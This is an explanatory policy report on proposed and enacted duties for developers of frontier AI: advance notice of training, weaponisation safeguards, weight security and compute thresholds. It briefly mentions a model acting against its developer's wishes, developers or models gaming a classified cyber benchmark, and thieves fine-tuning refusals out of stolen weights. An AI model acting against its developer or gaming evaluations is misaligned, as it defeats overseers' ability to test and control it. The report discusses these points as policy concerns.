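# Duties of developers of very compute-intensive AI: notifying government, safeguarding against weaponisation and protecting models from theft

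## What are the three duties, and which of them are law?

The largest artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train them on very large clusters of computers. Since 2023 governments and legislators have proposed three duties for these developers: to tell the government before they train such a model, to build in safeguards that keep it from helping people make weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, and to protect it from theft. Four United States senators proposed all three together in a short framework in April 2024, which Congress never enacted. As of December 2026, European Union law imposes a version of all three. California, New York and Illinois have passed milder versions of the safeguard and security duties, though only California's law is fully in effect. No federal statute imposes any of the three on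 American developers in general.

### Training runs, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a very long calculation. It takes in text or images as numbers, multiplies and adds them billions of times, and produces an output, such as the next word of a reply. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how an input becomes an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

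The weights begin as random values, and a training run turns them into useful ones. In the main part of the run, the developer's computers feed the model a passage of text, have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and measure the error. They then calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjust it accordingly. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. Shorter stages of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning usually follow. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

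Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total, like the distance a car has covered. The speed of a chip, in FLOP per second, looks confusingly similar in print. A rule of thumb gives the total for the main stage of training. Each weight takes part in about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so that

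C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations. (Many recent designs use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and N then counts only that fraction.) Most of the American laws and bills draw their line at 10^26, and a general-purpose model above it is what they call a frontier model.

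The Nvidia H100, which filled many AI data centres from 2023 on, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that lower rate, 10^26 operations would take one chip roughly 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months. At the 2024 price of roughly $30,000 each, those 30,000 chips would cost about $900 million, before buildings, electricity and staff. Fewer of the newer chips are needed for the same work, but training runs have grown too.

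That expense is a large part of why regulation came to focus on a few developers. A rule based on compute leaves out nearly everyone, including universities, start-ups, and firms that build products on other companies' models. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended the bill on this ground. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that it bears "only on the handful of companies" at the leading edge. Using compute is also practical, especially for the duty to give notice. A developer has to reserve chips, power and months of time, so it knows the approximate compute before the run begins, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

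Compute is also loosely linked to ability. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a new and dangerous ability is likely to appear first in one of the largest. The loose link is a problem because training methods improve, and a later model can match an older one with less compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead sorts models by their tested ability in cyber operations. Such a test can catch a small but capable model, but it comes after training.

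### The senators' framework of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a letter with a proposal of about two pages. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the proposal as the first framework in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI. The senators were concerned about misuse by foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors". They were equally explicit that regulation should leave American industry ahead of its rivals. Romney called the proposal a starting point for discussion.

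The full text of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies. AGORA mistakenly labels it "enacted". The senators were asking for comments on it until 17 May, and neither chamber voted on it.

The framework covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. No publicly known model had crossed that compute threshold in April 2024, and the senators acknowledged this by describing their subject as models "still yet to be developed". The framework does not cover bias, privacy, employment or disinformation. It also leaves out the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes, which most later American laws and bills have added.

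The framework covers three stages. At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers are, especially foreign ones. The three duties apply at the development stage. Developers would have to notify an oversight body when they were developing a frontier model and before they started training runs. They would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent models from being leaked early or stolen. The oversight body might also require them to report on how they had met these last two duties.

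At the deployment stage, the developer would submit the finished model for evaluation and obtain a licence before releasing it. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might be restricted to vetted customers or limited public use. The evaluation "would only consider" whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. Read literally, this means a developer with good safeguards but careless security would still get its licence. The cybersecurity standards would therefore need a separate means of enforcement, which the framework does not provide.

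On who should do the overseeing, the senators offered Congress four options:

- a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, on the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks;
- the Department of Commerce, through its standards institute (NIST) and its export-control bureau;
- the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and classified material;
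- a new agency.

Whichever body Congress chose would need AI scientists and engineers, as well as weapons specialists, on loan from other agencies if necessary. It would also report to Congress on new risks so that the rules could change with the technology.

The framework, which people still refer to, does not specify a notice period, a measure of whether a safeguard is sufficient, a security standard or a penalty. Its contribution was mainly to set out which duties go together and the order in which they apply.

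### Why the duties go together

Suppose a company plans a training run that will produce a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Outsiders may not know the model exists until the company announces it. If the company notifies the government before training, the government knows where to look and has some months to prepare. It could, for example, find testers with the right security clearances or ask, before there are any weights worth stealing, how the company plans to store them.

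Safeguards then govern what authorised users can do. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of users who keep making such requests. The filters and account checks run on the developer's own computers, so someone who steals the weights and runs them elsewhere avoids both. The refusals are trained into the weights, but a thief can train them out using far less compute than the original training took. Because theft defeats the safeguards, a government that relies on them also has reason to care about how well developers protect their models from theft.

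Likewise, even perfect security around the weights won't prevent weaponisation if the public service answers questions about making pathogens for anyone with an account.

The senators put security under development rather than release because the weights can be stolen before the model is released. A developer saves copies of them throughout the training run, and staff may use the finished model internally for months before the public sees it. A licence required at release would come too late to prevent a theft during that time.

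The tie between safeguards and security is tight, I would say tighter than the tie of either to notice.

A legislature can require safeguards against weaponisation and protection against theft, and check compliance afterwards, without requiring advance notice of training runs. Notice helps protect people only if an agency has the staff and legal power to act on it. It also creates a security risk, because government records of who is training what, and where, would interest the same spies who want the weights. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, under which sensitive details of models would accumulate in federal systems.

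Security has a further political advantage because it appeals to people who doubt the weapons scenarios. A rival who steals a model gets the product of a billion-dollar training run, whether or not the model could help anyone make a weapon. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", but its introduction also warns against technology being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes both passages.

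### The instruments and their status

In the table, "notice" means telling a public authority about a training run. If an instrument contains a weaker provision instead, the entry describes that provision.

| Instrument | Sponsor or signatory | Status, December 2026 | Notice | Safeguards | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | President Biden | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Yes | Report test results | Report protections |
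| Senators' framework (April 2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Proposal only | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act (June 2024) | European Parliament and Council | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Yes, once the developer knows the model will qualify | Yes | Yes |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Lapsed January 2025 | Before release only | Yes | Yes |
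| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Sen. Wiener; Gov. Newsom | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | Developer's own published rules | Developer's own published rules |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Bores, Gounardes; Gov. Hochul | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | Developer's own published rules | Developer's own published rules |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | President Trump | In force, voluntary | Voluntary, before release | No duty | No duty |
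| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Gov. Pritzker | Signed; first duties apply from 1 January 2027 | No | Own rules, with outside audit | Own rules, with outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Obernolte, Trahan | Bill in House committees | Developers register, runs do not | Own rules above a federal minimum | Own rules above a federal minimum |
| American AI Security Act (September 2026) | Gottheimer, Lawler | Bill in the House | Before release only | Government testing | None reported |

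The duty to notify government before training has fared worst of the three. American developers had to notify the federal government for less than fifteen months, under President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to report their training plans, test results and security measures, but not to adopt any particular safeguard or security measure. Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

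By then the senators had moved away from early notice. On 19 December 2024 the four, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced their framework as a bill, whose text is in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have had federal agencies write binding standards for safeguards and for the security of weights. It added radiological weapons to the list of risks and replaced the licence with a government review that could end in a ban on release. But a developer would have notified the government only when it wanted to deploy a model. To learn about activity before that point, the government would have relied on owners of very large data centres reporting where the centres were and who owned them. The threshold for reporting was 10^20 operations a second, at which a facility running at its theoretical peak performs 10^26 operations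 in under twelve days. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after it was introduced.

Every later American measure has omitted early notice or weakened it. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, but they may decline. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with a new official at the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which lists no duty to announce a training run. One likely reason is that companies already make releases public but treat training plans as trade secrets. As a result, the government sees little of the months of training and internal use, when the weights can already be stolen. By contrast, the EU AI Act requires developers to give notice once they know that a model will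 reach the Act's compute threshold, which can be before training ends or even starts.

Safeguards and security are more widely required than notice before training, and the safeguards usually take the same form. CSIS compared six American state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and two voluntary schemes. All nine required developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. Nearly all also required protection of the weights. Notice before training was not among these common requirements.

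Under the state laws, a developer writes and publishes its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and for securing its weights, and is then held to them. The 2024 framework would have gone much further by having the government set the standard. An earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, included a duty to be able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group, calls one of the most significant AI regulations in the country. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and those closer to existing industry practice became law. This could be evidence of sensible compromise, or a sign that the laws require little that companies were not already doing.

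New York followed in December 2025. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck (2026) found that Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to the Californian text, though the two still differ in scope. Illinois came third, on 6 July 2026, and was the first state to require an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. Dunne (2026), of George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, reads the three laws as deliberately coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and incident reports, and Illinois the audit. Since the largest developers do business in all three states, together the laws may come close to a national rule.

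The federal government has tried more than once to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules his administration judged onerous. The administration's position shifted somewhat in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. White House officials considered a compulsory review of such models before release, then settled on the voluntary scheme of Executive Order 14409. The day the order was issued, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

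Two bills in the House would replace the voluntary arrangement with a compulsory one. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of a broader draft they released in June and would apply the state approach nationwide. It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its stated targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracker's record of the bill, shows that it was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September.

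Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 18 September, would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could test their use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, points out that this conflicts directly with the president's order, which rules out compulsory clearance. Such testing would show whether safeguards work, but Mills describes no duty to protect the model weights.

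Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubts that senators would introduce one before the November election. Members of the newly elected Congress have shown more interest in regulation. However, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that the president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill they pass. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes that constraint as a chance for a narrower law. Both House bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they have become law, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

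## Which models and developers would be covered?

Nearly all of these laws and bills identify models by training compute, and several then use a company's revenue or spending to decide how much it has to do. The compute total depends on which operations one counts, and a threshold that covers the right models this year may miss them, or cover far too many, two years later.

### Estimating a model's compute

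Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion weights (engineers usually call them parameters) and has 35 trillion tokens of text to train it on. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26

operations, 5% above the American line. The company could get under the line by cutting the text to 33 trillion tokens, which makes 0.99 × 10^26, and the model would probably be hardly any worse. It could also change the design. If the model used only 50 billion of its weights for each token, the total would fall to 1.05 × 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold and just above the European one.

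Outsiders have to estimate how much compute a model took to train. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, keeps a list of models that it estimates took more than 10^25 operations. It calculates the compute from the number of weights and training tokens if the company has published them, or from the chips used and how long they ran if the company has disclosed those instead. For many of the best-known models it has neither, so it infers the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tested this last method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the European threshold. A government will usually have to ask the developer whether a model near a threshold is above it.

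### What goes into the total

The formula covers only the main stage of training, known as pre-training. Suppose a developer spends 0.9 × 10^26 operations on pre-training and another 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make its model a frontier model, but the developer has no duties if only pre-training counts.

California's law counts both. Its definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, add the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses almost the same words. (In the copy on Rep. Trahan's website the exponent has turned into a multiplication sign, "10✖26", which taken literally is 260 operations. This is plainly a misprint.)

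The later stages of training used to take too little compute to matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that when legislators first wrote compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99% of training compute. By 2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% and expected that share to grow. The share is 18% in the example above.

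Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, go on to list cases that a definition of this kind leaves open:

- Developers now train on text that other models wrote. Does the compute that produced the text count?
- Runs often fail and restart from a saved copy. Does the developer count the lost work?
- If a model goes on learning while customers use it, does every operation it performs become training?
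- If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, and the successor's own training stays under the line, is the successor covered?

Critics expect states to count training compute differently, so that a model could be covered in one state and exempt in the next, and they expect companies to choose whichever method keeps them under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training records, at some cost and with little gain in safety. This objection is reasonable for models close to the threshold. It is much weaker for a run at four or five times the threshold, which would be covered under any plausible method, and the leading developers' runs are moving into that range.

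Companies that fine-tune someone else's model raise a separate problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. If the original developer's compute counted towards the total, a start-up with a few dozen chips would become a frontier developer as soon as it fine-tuned a large open-weight model. California avoids this by covering only a person who has used, or intends to use, the required compute. Including intent also means that the law covers a developer from the start of the training run. The House bill omits that wording and covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so it is less clear whether the start-up would be covered.

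### The thresholds compared

| Instrument | Compute line | Other test of the model | Test of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | None | None |
| Senators' framework (2024) | 10^26 | Broadly capable, or intended for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose | None |
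| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training compute costs over $100 million | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | General-purpose | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | General-purpose | Three tiers, by revenue and spending |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | None |

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no finding in the research literature suggests that danger begins at 10^26 operations. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold is therefore about half of GPT-4's total, and the American threshold is almost five times that total.

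In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. The American thresholds allow neither.

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. These models are far smaller than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. The biological threshold ended with the order, and none of the later American measures in the table replaces it. The senators' framework included models intended for bioengineering, but only above the same 10^26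 threshold as other models. Epoch AI searched for biological models above even 10^25 and found none, so that part of the framework would not have covered any models.

California's law and the FRONTIER Act do not cover such models. Both apply only to a "foundation model", meaning one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A model that only designs proteins does not qualify, whatever its size. One defence of this limit is that a specialised tool mostly helps people who already have the training to use it, while a general model can coach a beginner. But the limit also means that the duty to safeguard against biological weapons does not apply to some of the software most closely related to them.

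### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act sorts companies above the compute threshold into three tiers. Its two financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None of those below |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
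| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a government-licensed private verifier |

Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company can move up a tier mid-year.

A company must meet both tests to enter a tier. This exempts a large business with one modest AI project, but also a laboratory that spends billions of investors' money and sells almost nothing. California tests only revenue, which must exceed $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $60 million in sales and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under California's law. A laboratory that kept a powerful model for its own research and earned less than $50 million would escape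 the heavier duties under both, even though its weights would be just as attractive to a thief.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would close that gap. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, combines the 10^26 line with a minimum of $100 million spent on model training in the past year. The blueprint has no revenue test and applies to models that a company uses only internally.

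### How many are over the line?

Epoch AI's list, which runs only to the middle of 2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch thinks are below that level but might be above it. Twelve developers built the 33. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the other two are France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. Only two models were above 10^26 FLOP. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

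The numbers have certainly risen since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that the compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A separate Epoch AI research summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. One has to rely on forecasts for a total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from trends in investment, chip prices and the spread of model sizes. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

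*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. These totals also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI's forecast treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because the company built R1 on V3. A regulator that counted every release would have a longer list.

There are far fewer developers than models because each company trains several. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. That is a manageable number for an agency, and it can remain so even as the number of models grows into the hundreds.

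### How the threshold ages

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and the models that people can train below the threshold must stay harmless. Algorithmic progress, meaning anything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, threatens the second condition. It includes better model designs, training methods and data.

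The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered the senators' request for comments in May 2024. According to MIRI's *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves roughly every eight months, so the threshold would probably have to come down over time. At that rate, after three halvings, a developer in April 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in April 2024 using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. By December 2026, after a fourth halving, the figure would be 6.25 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

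The eight months came from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and put the halving time at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. After two years, the saving would be about fortyfold at the short end of that interval and about threefold at the long end.

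That study describes the years before 2024, and later estimates are mostly higher. Ho's own best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was that the compute needed falls tenfold each year when reinforcement learning and the other late stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. It found a 16-fold or 60-fold fall each year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

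| Estimate | Yearly saving | Compute that matches a 10^26 model two years on |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-month halving (2024) | 2.8× | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10^24 |
| MIRI, later estimate | 16× to 60× | 3.9 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^22 |

The estimates vary very widely, Ho explains, because few companies publish how much compute they use, tests go out of date before they can show a long trend, and some developers train their models to do well on the tests. He also accepts that a critic's objection could mean the rate in one of his own papers was up to nine times too fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measured the fall in compute directly. Its median result was about ten, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and it called the method "quite unreliable".

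The high estimates may also overstate the danger from small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a couple of improvements that help more as compute increases. If so, a developer with a small cluster would get only a small part of the benefit. However, the paper extrapolates from experiments with tiny models to runs at least 100,000 times larger, and it leaves out gains from better data.

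Even so, the faster estimates matter more for setting a threshold, because they measure how quickly other developers catch up with the leading laboratory. Once that laboratory shows that an ability is possible, others find ways to reach it with less compute. A fixed threshold fails when they can reach a dangerous ability while staying below it. Slower progress would only delay this. If efficiency merely doubles each year, then after two years a developer needs only a quarter of the compute to reach the same ability.

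A leading developer's newer models can also use less training compute than its earlier ones. GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, neither model met California's definition of a frontier model, but the estimate is uncertain enough that GPT-4.5 could have.

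### Raising the line or lowering it

Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Lowering the compute threshold would take another act of Congress. This restriction conflicts with the bill's own instructions to set each threshold where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

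One argument for raising the threshold is that growth in compute is likely to push hundreds of models past 10^26 operations within a few years. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that covering so many models would distract officials from the most advanced systems and burden companies that pose no special danger. Letting an agency raise the threshold but not lower it would also reassure small developers that the agency won't later extend the rules to them.

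Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch the few developers at the frontier, the threshold has to rise with the size of their training runs. At fivefold growth a year, a threshold of 10^26 becomes 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If the aim is to cover every model that could guide an amateur to a pathogen, the threshold has to follow the least compute needed to build one. If that amount halves every eight months, the threshold falls to 1.25 × 10^25 over the same two years. The two results differ by a factor of 200, so no single number can serve both aims. Notice of training plans fits the first aim, because the government wants to learn early about abilities nobody has seen. Safeguards against weaponisation fit the second, because a model does not become less dangerous when other models become stronger.

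ARI would let the regulator adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

### Distillation and computing in use

Developers can also get a capable model with a low training-compute total through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one (doing this to another company's model without permission is a form of theft). In an early demonstration cited by Epoch AI, researchers made a small copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of its ability for 3% of the compute. The definitions in California's law and the FRONTIER Act contain no rule that adds the large model's compute to the small one's. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments, also covered any model distilled from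 a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

The other way is to spend compute when people use the model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers, and on many tasks it does better the longer it runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version released alongside it, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably below 10^25 too.

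Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the threshold regimes of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none of them counts the computing a model uses when it runs. According to Ansari, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative, but it is well established that more computing at this stage can make up for less training. The extra computing is needed for every question, so a thief who ran a small model this way would need many more chips than its size suggests. Ansari concludes that training compute still works as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but is not enough on its own.

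### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 identifies covered models by their cyber capabilities, without first screening them by compute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.

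The level is also secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would share it with developers only "as appropriate", while companies wanted to know early whether a model in development was likely to qualify. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the voluntary framework that officials had shown to selected companies. The framework defined a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define the last two terms. It excluded open models, though the order makes no such exception. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed its coverage among the questions nobody outside could answer.

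Publishing the test questions would show foreign governments what the NSA can measure, and developers could train their models to pass or fail the test. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but they apply less well to keeping secret who has to take the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers at least know when they are under review.

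The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but expert in virology would not meet the order's definition.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a rule applies only once a model shows a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for one. They would base coverage on the company instead of the model. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would then apply to everything the company does at the frontier. Banking and insurance law often regulates companies in this way, because the products change quickly and the risk lies in how the whole firm behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be.

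Covering whole companies based on their spending suits the security duty well. A foreign service that stole a company's training methods could build its own powerful model without copying any weights, and a rule about models would not apply to that theft. Nor would it apply to an employee who sabotaged internal safety systems. A company-wide rule also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Spending is easier to track than compute, and a high threshold would exempt start-ups.

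Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that the trick would be obvious among so few companies. The proposal's main weakness, which the compute threshold shares, is that it would miss dangerous models from developers who spend far less than $1 billion. This matters because followers catch up quickly. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, Ball and Ramakrishnan write, a rule for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer for smaller developers.

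The FRONTIER Act already uses a mixture, identifying developers by a compute threshold and ranking them by spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such mixtures as a sensible intermediate step. Some mixture may be unavoidable for the duty to notify, because a rule that identifies the company must still specify what the company has to announce. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals and disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability. This avoids counting operations, but it leaves developers to judge which of their training runs are major.

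## What must a developer tell the government, and when?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to tell the government that it is about to train a frontier model. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold. The most detailed notification scheme drafted so far is a rule that the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024 but never brought into force. Later American proposals have mostly kept the rule's requirement to report on existing models but dropped its requirement to give notice of planned ones.

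### The Commerce Department's rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from developers but left the forms and dates open. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, began on 26 January 2024 by sending a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of the kind the order described. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have made such reporting a standing duty.

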